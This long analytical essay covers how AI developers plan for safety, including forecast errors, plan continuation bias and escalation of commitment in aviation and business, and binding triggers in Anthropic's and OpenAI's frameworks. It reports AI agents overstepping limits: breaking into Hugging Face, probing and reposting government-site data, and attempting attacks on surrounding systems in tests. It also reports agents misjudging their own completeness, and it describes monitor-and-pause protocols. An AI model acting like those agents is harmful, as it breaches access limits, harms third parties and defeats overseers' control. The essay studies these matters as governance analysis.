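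Many readers took away only the date in the title. The scenario reached well beyond AI specialists, and that May Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer he had read it. Others distrusted it because it was so specific. Ali Farhadi, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the New York Times that it didn't seem to be based on scientific evidence. Nobody compared the scenario with a vaguer version, so we can't tell how much the detail added to the confidence of the readers who were persuaded.

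The most thorough criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal and had examined the code behind the timeline forecast. The forecast started from the length of task that AI systems could complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, and projected how quickly this would double. The authors gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, then n doublings take

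D + 0.9D + 0.9²D + … = 10D(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

The total never exceeds 10D, however large n becomes. If D is five months, ten doublings take about 33 months and twenty take about 44. An AI that starts out a thousand times less capable (ten doublings behind) therefore reaches the same level only 11 months later, compared with 50 months later if every doubling took five months. In this version, the date depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on measurements of what AI can do now. Titotal also showed that the model fitted past data poorly, and that several other curves fitted about as well but gave very different dates.

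This is the kind of false precision Manski described. Titotal had seen some people base life decisions on the model, and objected to this most. But titotal could find the problem only because the model's equations and code were public.

Eli Lifland, who had worked on the forecast, agreed with several of the criticisms and corrected errors, and the group paid titotal a bounty. He still defended the idea that doublings would speed up, arguing that an AI with sufficiently general skills should eventually be able to do tasks of any length. In December 2025 the group released a new model, which put full automation of programming about three years later than the old one had. Some newspapers reported this as the authors giving up a prediction of doom in 2027, but they objected that they had never been confident in that year.

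In early 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025. It judged that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the things it could measure, and that most of its qualitative predictions were on track. The scenario had placed the superhuman programmer in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that would take about 35 months, which moves the date to about March 2028. By July 2026, in Plan A, the group was using 2030 as its date for superintelligence without an international deal.

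As of December 2026, the scenario's most important dates are still in the future. It correctly predicted that AI agents would soon do much of the programming at the leading developers, but it was wrong that China would by now have gathered its top AI researchers into one state-led project, since Chinese companies are still releasing competing models. AI has advanced quickly enough this year that the later forecasts don't prove the first one was too early. Even if the superhuman programmer does appear in 2027, titotal's criticism of the model will still be correct, because a poorly supported forecast can turn out to be right.

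### Which details help

*AI 2027* stated its uncertainty in notes and supplements, while the date was in the title. A developer can avoid this by putting the range in the same sentence as the date. Suppose a draft plan contains this sentence: "By late 2028, our interpretability tools will verify that each new model is safe." It describes a single path with an unqualified date, and staff who have to explain how it will come true will probably believe it more afterward.

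The developer could instead write that it expects the tools to be ready between 2028 and 2033, with a 30% chance that they never will be. It could add that this assumes researchers can find deliberately hidden aims in test models, and that if they miss more than one in twenty, the company won't give new models access to its training code. This version is more detailed, but a reader can see what would make it wrong, and the developer has had to think about failure, which took up only 3% of the students' thoughts.

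The 30% may be little better than a guess, so it is also worth stating how far to trust it, which is Knight's second judgment. The company could report, for example, that five members of staff gave answers from 10% to 60%. It needs to settle on a single figure only if it would choose different restrictions at 10% than at 60%.

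## Do plans trap the people who hold them?

A company with honest ranges in its plan could still come to harm by following the plan after the facts had changed. Opponents of detailed plans expect this to happen. They can cite evidence from aviation and laboratory experiments, but that evidence concerns two different mechanisms.

Plan continuation bias is the tendency to carry on with a plan after conditions have changed enough to make it wrong. People miss the change, or they notice it and don't act. This can happen even when they have spent nothing on the plan. Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course because of the money, time or reputation one has already invested in it. People who escalate often know that things are going badly.

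Suppose a developer monitors its models by reading their written reasoning. If the reasoning becomes slightly less informative with each new model and staff keep trusting the monitoring, they show plan continuation bias. If the research director knows the monitoring is failing and doubles its budget because she championed it, she is escalating her commitment. Better measurements would help the staff but probably not the director.

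### Crews who press on

On 1 June 1999, American Airlines Flight 1420 approached Little Rock, Arkansas, with a thunderstorm nearby. The crew had seen the lightning but could not yet tell whether they would land before the storm arrived. Controllers then reported shifting winds, gusts, heavy rain and low visibility in separate messages over several minutes. The crew changed runways, tried a visual approach, switched to an instrument approach and landed. In the rush they forgot to arm the spoilers, wing panels that help an aircraft brake. The jet left the runway at high speed, and 11 people died, including the captain.

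Benjamin Berman and Key Dismukes analysed the crash in a 2006 article for the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine. The crash was one of 19 airline accidents in a NASA study they had just finished, and they found signs of plan continuation bias in at least nine. They think almost any experienced crew with the same information would have been vulnerable to similar errors. Airlines want flights to be punctual and cheap as well as safe, and the signs of danger arrive in fragments that a busy crew has to piece together. A crew that expects the storm is still some way off is also less likely to notice signs that it has arrived. Pressing on then creates more work, which leaves less attention for judging whether the landing will succeed.

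NASA colleagues had found the same pattern earlier. American accident investigators had identified tactical decision errors in 25 of 37 accidents that crews had helped to cause. Orasanu and Martin (1998) examined those cases in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making* and found that crews had commonly continued with their original plan when another course looked more prudent. They suggested four contributing factors: ambiguous cues, underestimated risk, conflicting goals and a failure to think through the consequences.

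Orasanu and Martin also pointed out that they knew about these decisions only because the flights had ended badly, a limitation both studies share. If crews on thousands of safe flights decide the same way, accident files can't show how much the decision adds to the risk.

### Thunderstorms near Dallas

Rhoda and Pawlak, of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, looked at ordinary flights instead. In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft* (1999), they compared storm radar with the tracks of aircraft arriving in the Dallas area on nine stormy days in 1997. In 1,952 encounters with storm cells, pilots flew through the storm 1,310 times and went around it 642 times.

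Air traffic controllers had a rule of thumb that pilots avoid rain of level 3 or higher on a six-level scale. The rule held fairly well more than 25 kilometres from the airport, where pilots flew through such weather in 157 of 611 encounters (26%). Within 25 kilometres, they flew through it in 266 of 297 (90%).

Pilots also flew through heavy weather more often when another aircraft had used the same route in the previous ten minutes (56% of encounters) than when none had (26%). Far from the airport, crews running more than 15 minutes late flew through it in 14 of 36 encounters (39%), compared with 31 of 175 (18%) for other crews.

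These figures are consistent with people holding to a plan more firmly as they near the goal, but Rhoda and Pawlak wrote that they couldn't tell why pilots acted as they did without talking to them. Aircraft have less room to turn aside close to the airport, and those that did so flew much longer routes on average. The pilots may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that changing course was no longer worth it. On either explanation, a decision point does more good if it comes early, while changing course is still easy.

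Like a pilot following another aircraft through a storm, an AI developer may take comfort from a competitor that has released a similar model without disaster. But storms can worsen within minutes, so one aircraft's safe passage doesn't guarantee the next one's, and a competitor's model may differ in ways that outsiders can't see.

### A written rule that crews ignore

Airlines have a more formal trigger for abandoning a landing. By a set height, often 1,000 feet, the aircraft should be stable, meaning its speed, rate of descent, path and configuration are all within limits. If it isn't, airline policy requires the crew to go around, which means climbing away and trying again.

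In March 2000 Southwest Airlines Flight 1455 reached 1,000 feet above the runway at Burbank, California, more than 50 knots too fast and descending at over three times the desired rate. The first officer saw that the approach was outside the limits but said nothing, because the captain was doing all he could to correct it. The aircraft crashed through a fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a service station. Two passengers were seriously injured.

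Crews break this rule nearly every time it applies. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the same foundation, states that between 3.5% and 4% of approaches are unstable and that crews go around in only about 3% of them. In 100,000 approaches, then, up to 4,000 would be unstable, and crews would continue about 3,880 of those. The great majority would land safely, and Berman and Dismukes argue that this is part of the problem, because each success makes pilots think the next deviation is less risky.

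To find out why crews continue, researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots for Blajev and Curtis. They randomly assigned pilots who had recently flown both kinds of approach to recall either a go-around or an unstable approach they had continued. Asked on a six-point scale whether the instability had seemed risky or unmanageable, pilots recalling a go-around averaged 4.2 and those recalling a continued approach averaged 2.4. The second group knew they had landed safely, which may have lowered their ratings. Even so, many regretted continuing. Their average agreement that they should have decided differently was 4.15, compared with 1.43 for the go-around group.

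The survey also found several reasons why the rule has so little effect. Pilots thought the criteria were unrealistic, and fewer than half of those who had continued the approach expected a reprimand. Managers were mostly disengaged. Colleagues also influenced the decision, as 56% of the pilots recalling a go-around said somebody had prompted the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those recalling a landing.

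The pilots' complaint about the criteria has some merit. Just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had made a fully stable approach. Going around has its own dangers, and crews reported a potentially hazardous outcome in about one go-around in ten. Blajev and Curtis therefore wanted airlines to revise the criteria as well as enforce them. They also recommended automatic cockpit alerts, compliance targets, and follow-up without punishment after every landing from an unstable approach. A couple of airlines had told them off the record that their own compliance was close to 100%, which, if true, shows that a well-managed rule can work.

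This is uncomfortable for advocates of adaptive planning. The go-around rule meets most of the checklist for adaptive plans, including a signpost, a trigger value, a prepared action and a decision-maker on the spot with full authority, yet crews ignore it about 97% of the time. For an AI developer, publishing a trigger is easier than acting on it.

### Spending more because of what is already spent

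Barry Staw's 1976 experiment is the classic study of escalation. He had 240 business students play a finance executive at a company with falling profits. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research, and the other half read that a predecessor had made the choice. All the students then saw five more years of results, in which the chosen division had done either well or badly. They then divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the division that had received the first investment roughly $8 million to $9.5 million.

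Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer studied sunk costs, which are costs that can't be recovered. A rational decision-maker should compare only future costs and benefits. In 1985 they asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that had spent $9 million of a $10 million budget on a plane that radar couldn't detect, when a competitor began selling a better one. About 85% would spend the last $1 million to finish the plane. When the company had not yet started work on such a plane, only 17% would spend $1 million on it.

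They also ran a test with real money, giving a discount to randomly chosen buyers of season tickets at a university theatre. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price went to about four plays out of five, and those with a discount went to about 3.3. The difference largely disappeared in the second half.

In 2012, Dustin Sleesman and colleagues combined several decades of such studies and found that personal responsibility and sunk costs both increased escalation on average. But an average of published studies will be too high if researchers publish mainly positive results, and attempts to repeat Staw's experiment have had mixed results. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no escalation among 365 participants, who put more money into the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension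 of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, partly supported Staw's result. The evidence for the sunk cost effect is somewhat stronger. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues tested a version of it on more than 6,000 people and replicated it, though the effect was small.

Escalation can still be enormous when an organisation's survival is at stake. Jerry Ross and Staw traced the history of the Shoreham nuclear power station on Long Island. In the 1960s, its owner estimated that the plant would cost about $75 million. The company gave it up in 1989, after spending more than $5 billion, without ever running it commercially. By the later years, the company had invested so much that abandoning the plant could have bankrupted it. However, researchers choose such cases because they ended badly, and people who persist with a struggling project are sometimes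 right.

### What helps people stop

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Staw compared ways to reduce escalation. Two that worked were setting a minimum result in advance and agreeing to change policy if the project fell short of it, and judging people by how they made the decision instead of how it turned out. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists a failed attempt to repeat the second result but no attempt to repeat the first. The evidence for limits set in advance is therefore encouraging but thin.

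People can also plan when to reconsider without fixing what they will decide. Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had participants form a plan to deliberate at a critical point. In three experiments, two of them based on poker, this made people less likely to stick to a failing course.

There is also direct evidence that planning can narrow people's attention. E. J. Masicampo and Roy Baumeister found in 2012 that people who had made a specific plan for reaching a goal could be less likely to take another opportunity when one appeared. These people had planned how to reach the goal, whereas Doerflinger's participants planned when to reconsider. A safety plan can include both, and one that includes only methods and dates is more likely to trap the people who hold it, as critics fear.

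Another remedy is to have a different person decide whether to continue. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput followed 132 California banks for nine years and found that banks were more likely to recognise bad loans after senior managers had left. The laboratory evidence is less clear. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy* records a mixed outcome for a 2022 study of whether changing the responsible person reduces escalation. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues earlier found that people who preferred the failing option escalated even when they hadn't made the original choice. An AI developer would therefore gain little by passing the decision from a research programme's founder to the founder's deputy. It would do better to choose someone who doubted the programme from the start or who works on a rival approach.

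The psychologist Gary Klein recommends a premortem, in which team members imagine before a project begins that it has failed and each write down why. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested this with 178 people who were judging a university's plan for a flu epidemic. The premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing pros and cons or giving an ordinary critique did. The researchers didn't test whether premortems make people abandon failing projects sooner. The most useful result may be the list of reasons for failure, which can help a team choose what to monitor.

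Berman and Dismukes recommend something similar for pilots. Before the workload rises, a crew should ask what happens if its assumptions are wrong, how it would find out, and whether it would find out in time. They add that an airline serious about its landing criteria should publish them as firm rules, train pilots to follow them and check that they do, because pilots may think they can bend a strongly worded suggestion.

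### Research agents

Developers now give research projects to AI agents, so an agent may be the first able to notice that an approach is failing. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave Staw's task to OpenAI's o4-mini in 2,000 trials. On average, the model gave $4.65 million of the $20 million to the division it had chosen earlier if that division had then done badly, and $14.41 million if it had done well, the reverse of what Staw's students did. But the test used one model and a short, well-known exercise that may have been in its training data, so it reveals little about how agents behave on a long project.

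Longer projects have gone worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Over dozens of rounds of revision, the AI reviewers they consulted never recommended accepting the work, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings.

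Sunk costs don't explain this well, because both agents finished with more than half of their budget unspent. Plan continuation bias describes it better, although nobody knows whether the causes resemble those in people. The study covers only two projects, and stronger models have come out since. The agents were also told to produce a paper and had no option to report failure instead.

*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark from October, found a related problem. Agents recognised that they hadn't met a requirement, then recorded the shortfall or settled for a worse solution. One agent wrote a program to check whether its experiments were complete, but based it on the experiments it had launched instead of the original plan, so the program missed those the agent had never started. A company could make the same mistake by checking its safety work against its own progress reports.

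AI agents can also give up too easily. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes a research system in which some agents cling to one method and others change direction after a few failures they haven't understood. The system's designers have each agent review its recent work, write a policy for when to change direction, and follow that policy.

### How a safety plan could trap a company

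A published plan could make it harder for a company to abandon a research bet. Suppose Anthropic reached 2027, its target date for detecting most model problems, with interpretability tools that found only a third of the problems testers had planted. The company might sensibly give the work more money. But its managers' reputations would also depend on meeting the goal, and they might add money to protect their reputations, or lower the standard for "most".

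A schedule creates a different kind of pressure. If a plan calls for a safeguard to be ready in June and a new model to be trained in July, staff who find a fault in the safeguard in May will be tempted to press ahead, as the late crews near Dallas were. Contracts and bookings make it harder to change course, as the railway timetable did for the German General Staff in 1914.

Public claims can be the hardest to give up. A company that has told customers and regulators that its monitoring works has a reason not to look for evidence that it doesn't. Published commitments may also steer effort towards the wrong work. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has argued that the company's older rules distorted its safety research.

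However, these pressures can arise without a safety plan. Companies announce research goals, release dates and confidence in their safeguards at product launches and investor meetings. Repeating those promises in a safety plan makes them somewhat harder to abandon, but a company can also use the plan to write down when it would abandon them.

### Companies with no exit conditions

The laboratory evidence gives little reason to think that a company would be safer without a plan. Staw's students had no written plan, yet they escalated their commitment after making a single earlier choice. An AI developer has made thousands of choices, has spent billions on chips and data centres, and will train the next model unless somebody decides otherwise. Its managers can escalate their commitment to that course of action whether or not they have written it down.

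Without exit conditions, an employee who wants to stop has to persuade colleagues both that the danger is serious enough and that now is the time to act. Colleagues who want to continue can answer that the last model was fine. If the company has agreed beforehand to stop at a certain test result, the employee only has to show that result, and colleagues who want to continue have to justify an exception. The experiment on minimum targets supports this argument, but the record of the go-around rule is a reason not to rely on it, because pilots routinely make exceptions without having to justify them to anyone.

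A precise rule has some value even when people ignore it, because violations can be counted. The Flight Safety Foundation can report 3% compliance because airlines wrote down what a stable approach is and their aircraft record the data. Nobody could have counted violations of a policy to land only when it seemed wise. Shah's remark that Google DeepMind would "possibly" pause is also too vague for an outsider to show that the company had gone back on it.

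A developer can also avoid some of the faults in the airlines' rule. Suppose a trigger is reached in 40 of 1,000 tests, and only one of the 40 models is dangerous. Staff who override it every time will be right 39 times out of 40, and they will learn to override it. Making the response less disruptive may not be enough, since a go-around usually adds only minutes and crews still avoid it. The developer could instead run a second, more accurate test after the first alarm, so that staff have more reason to believe the alarms that remain. It could also give the decision to someone who didn't champion the model, and require a written reason for every override.

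Airlines can check compliance on thousands of unstable approaches a year, but an AI developer may reach its most important trigger only once. The developer can learn how its staff respond to triggers only by also setting them for smaller problems, such as a monitor missing more planted faults than it should, and counting how often staff act when one is reached.

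## Should triggers bind, and what happened when AI developers reached theirs

An airline writes the go-around rule and can enforce it on its pilots, but an AI developer's managers write their own triggers and can usually rewrite them. Supporters of adaptive planning disagree about whether managers should give up some of that freedom. Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reached thresholds they had set in advance, and their experience provides some evidence on the question.

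### The argument over binding

People who want binding triggers often cite Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew the Sirens' song would make him want to steer onto the rocks. A developer's managers can foresee a similar temptation, since a model that reaches a danger threshold will probably also be the company's most valuable product, with competitors close behind. If the managers then decide to carry on, outsiders can't tell whether the evidence or the money persuaded them.

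A believable promise also helps other people coordinate. A company that would stop if its competitors did needs to be confident that they will, and a competitor's assurance that it will use good judgment gives it little reason to be. Regulators can copy a specific promise into law, and people who worry about AI can consider it when deciding whether to work for the company.

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea of such policies in 2023 and later led the rewriting of Anthropic's. He argues that a rigid commitment makes it harder to do the wrong thing only if the people who wrote it foresaw the situation well enough to choose the right one. Otherwise it gets in the way of good decisions, and staff may satisfy the letter of a rule they think pointless instead of doing more useful work. Anthropic's policy led the company to concentrate on preventing theft of its model weights, partly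 by limiting how fast data could leave its network. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many duller improvements that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

Shah's example about training data supports his view for promises to use a particular method. If Google DeepMind had promised a few years ago to add more writing about alignment to its training data, it would by now have had to break the promise or do something that many researchers had come to think harmful. A promise to stop and investigate when a model deceives its overseers in tests would still have made sense after researchers changed their minds, because it doesn't depend on which training data turns out to help.

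An invented example separates the points in dispute. Suppose a model has reached a trigger, and p is the probability that the company really should pause. Pausing when it should is worth 100 points, and pausing when it needn't costs 20. Managers free to use their own judgment would wrongly carry on in 30% of the cases where they should pause, and rightly carry on in 80% of the cases where they needn't. A binding rule is then better on average if

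100 × 0.3 × p > 20 × 0.8 × (1 − p),

which is true when p is above about 0.35. If commercial pressure makes managers wrongly carry on 90% of the time, p needs to be only about 0.15. But if competitors keep going, one company's pause might prevent only a quarter of the harm. It would then be worth 25 points instead of 100, and p would have to be above 0.42 even with managers that biased.

People who favour binding triggers expect managers to be very biased. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can write a good trigger years ahead, which lowers p, and he expects competitors to carry on. The calculation also assumes that managers would obey a binding rule, but pilots seldom obey such rules.

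### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, when language models were still mostly chat programs. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company had to move from ASL-2 to the stricter ASL-3 safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic (2026) says it defined these two levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined because it couldn't yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

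The central promise of that first version, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was that Anthropic would pause scaling or delay releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures".

Anthropic's policy included an exception from the start, and the second version broadened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, compares the wording. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Under the second, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government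 to regulate.

Karnofsky believes that without the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) about chemical and biological weapons. Researchers gave priority to classifiers (separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones) largely because the policy required that resistance. The classifiers also had to work in every product. Staff in different departments, with different priorities, had to keep running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on exemptions, and make sure that companies reselling the models used the classifiers too. A public goal backed by the leadership made it much easier to get them to cooperate. Karnofsky is unsure whether this particular goal deserved so much effort, but he thinks it proved that a policy can get a company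 to do something hard.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the idea within months, adopting broadly similar frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish such frameworks.

The higher levels went worse. People generally understood them to require protecting model weights from state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic cites a RAND report that found the strongest standard of protection was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. The thresholds also turned out to be ambiguous, and across a wide range the company could show neither that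 a model was safe nor that it was dangerous. Governments had also done much less than Anthropic had hoped.

Karnofsky also says there was enormous pressure to find that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because the policy would call for a costly slowdown or pause if it had. He felt this pressure himself, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. This is a serious objection to harsh triggers, because the people who monitor the signpost usually work for the company that would have to pay for the response.

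Anthropic published version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, dropping the promise to pause. The company will keep some commitments whatever its competitors do, including its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures are now only recommendations for the whole industry. Two new documents partly replace the old promises. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public, nonbinding goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, and a Risk Report every three to six months assesses the overall danger from its models.

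Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's default. The company used to start from strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors had weaker ones, but it now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of it. They think Anthropic had three options. It could have kept its promise and fallen behind when it had to pause. It could have kept the promise on paper and used the escape clause when the time came, which would have given it a reason to argue that it was adding little to the danger. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They had already thought a real pause unlikely. But they fear that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing anything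 like the Risk Reports. They also think Anthropic could have made less demanding commitments, such as keeping a minimum number of staff on its safety goals or getting board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

Zvi agrees that Anthropic was right to admit early that it wouldn't keep the promise, but he still thinks it was a promise and that people relied on it. In an exchange he quotes, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic obviously hadn't read it. Hubinger has since said he was only describing the policy's conditions, not claiming that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the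 mast. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports the new version, concedes that he and many other staff showed poor judgment in making the commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed revisions and that this one took a year of effort, so nobody made it on a whim. He also complains that people treat any loosening as dishonourable. Zvi answers that their anger was the enforcement mechanism, because a voluntary promise holds only if breaking it harms the company. He argues that if people stop minding, later promises will mean less.

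The record supports Zvi's view that Anthropic made a promise. Its 2023 policy included a pledge, in bold type, to pause, with an exception for emergencies, and employees scolded people who doubted it. But the record also supports Karnofsky's view that the pledge was not a good one. Even Habryka, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, calls the old policy unworkable and thinks the company should never have published it.

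In adaptive planning terms, the policy had a trigger but no usable response. Hubinger had also cited a commitment to write the conditions for the level after ASL-3 by the time a model reached ASL-3. In February 2026, nine months after it activated ASL-3, Anthropic still described the higher levels as largely undefined. If the company had worked out earlier what those levels would require, it could have discovered much sooner that it couldn't meet their requirements alone.

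### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

The old policy was first tested by its ASL-3 threshold for biological weapons, which required stricter safeguards once a model passed it. In May 2025 Anthropic activated those safeguards although it couldn't establish whether its new model had passed the threshold. It could say only that it no longer had a good enough argument that the risk was low.

Anthropic therefore based its decision on a trigger written in advance, and used its judgment to resolve the doubt in favour of caution. This was feasible because the classifiers were nearly ready, as the policy had pushed staff to develop them, and Anthropic could keep training and selling the model with them in place. Anthropic reported that the costs were reasonable. This is good evidence that a company will honour a trigger when it has prepared the response and can bear the expense, but it is not much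 evidence about whether a company would honour a trigger that would stop its business.

The company also published a report explaining why it believed the safeguards met its standard. Karnofsky has noticed that when colleagues propose weakening a safeguard, someone often points out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

### OpenAI and Astra in August 2026

The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, is called Critical. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

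On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" this level in Astra, a model it was still developing. Staff had run the tests over the previous few days and reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, reduced the model's access to networks and tools, and began to monitor everything it did as an agent. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. In *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, Constantin (2026) also found that the steps followed the framework's rules, and thought this might be the first time a leading developer had slowed down because of its own model's capabilities.

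OpenAI had stopped some training before that for a different reason. In July, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Astra played no part in the attack. OpenAI immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume one by one under new controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company also paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Fortune (2026) also attributes the training pause to the break-in, and attributes further security restrictions to the early evidence about Astra's abilities.

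The framework had been little help with the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI defined many of its stronger security requirements in the weeks after the attack, when it already needed them, and decided that it would have to revise the framework. It has also reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team, which would leave other staff to apply the revised version.

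The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors, and it includes its own trigger. Automated detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. If these systems find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The rule should apply often enough for OpenAI to count how often staff follow it.

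On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed that Astra was Critical but judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to release the model. Some test results supported this judgment. In tests based on the July break-in, an earlier model without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempted cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier model.

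The trigger started the response within a day, but OpenAI used fresh judgment to end it less than four weeks later. OpenAI wanted to sell the model, and it also decided what counted as enough. Its decision may have been right, and outsiders could debate that using the tests it published, but they couldn't check the results against a standard that OpenAI had set before seeing them.

### OpenAI's second pause

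Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on 25 September, hours after disclosing several incidents from the summer. Agents searching federal websites had gone beyond their instructions. At the Department of Education, agents found keys that software developers use to access data, although they gathered only public information. Others took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The evaluation company Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

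OpenAI paused because of these incidents, not because of a capability threshold. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it had resumed by 23 October, four weeks later, after tightening security and cutting off internet access. An outsider could not have predicted that date from OpenAI's condition, which referred only to the company's own confidence. OpenAI might instead have named a test, such as a maximum number of unauthorised actions in 10,000 trial runs.

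Both training pauses count against the view that a developer will never stop without a binding rule. They also qualify what Karnofsky wrote in February, that he did not believe any frontier company would, on its own, pause or slow down significantly because of a policy like these. OpenAI did slow its work on Astra because of its framework, though only for weeks. The two training pauses came after its agents had misbehaved outside the company and the misbehavior had reached the news. If the first such failure could be fatal, as Yudkowsky expects, a company that waits for an incident before it pauses will act too late.

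### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Version 3.0 sets it at the point where a model could compress two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on the models it expected to have and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

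The old policy had used the same measure for its highest research threshold. Under the usual reading, Anthropic would have needed to protect its weights from state-backed attackers before going further, pause, or invoke the escape clause. Under version 3.0, as Williams and Freund describe it, the company had committed to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap, and it continued its work.

Anthropic therefore declared that it had reached a trigger written in advance, but only after making the required response much less demanding. Karnofsky's prediction and his critics' both came true. He had argued that people would report danger more honestly if doing so didn't force a pause, and Anthropic did declare the threshold met on expectation rather than proof. His critics had expected the promise to disappear before it became burdensome, and Anthropic dropped it less than nine months before that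 point.

### Devices between a promise and a free hand

A company can be held to a weaker commitment than an automatic pause. Under "comply or explain", which Britain adopted for company boards after the Cadbury report of 1992, a company follows a published code or states publicly why it hasn't. Anthropic's Roadmap works roughly this way, and the remark Karnofsky keeps hearing from colleagues suggests that having to explain can restrain people. But in Britain, Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud found in 2010 that companies departing from the code often gave standard explanations with very little information for shareholders. The method works better if somebody reads the explanations and can put pressure on the company over a bad one.

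Outside auditors could do that. Version 3.0 provides for a yearly review of whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures. It requires independent review of a Risk Report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has redacted much of the report. Williams and Freund object that the company otherwise sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them. Karnofsky wants regular reviews sooner, but he warns that a reviewer could do great damage with an unfair verdict based on secret information. He adds that truly impartial reviewers are scarce, partly because people at many safety non-profits have friends at Anthropic or may hope for donations from its staff.

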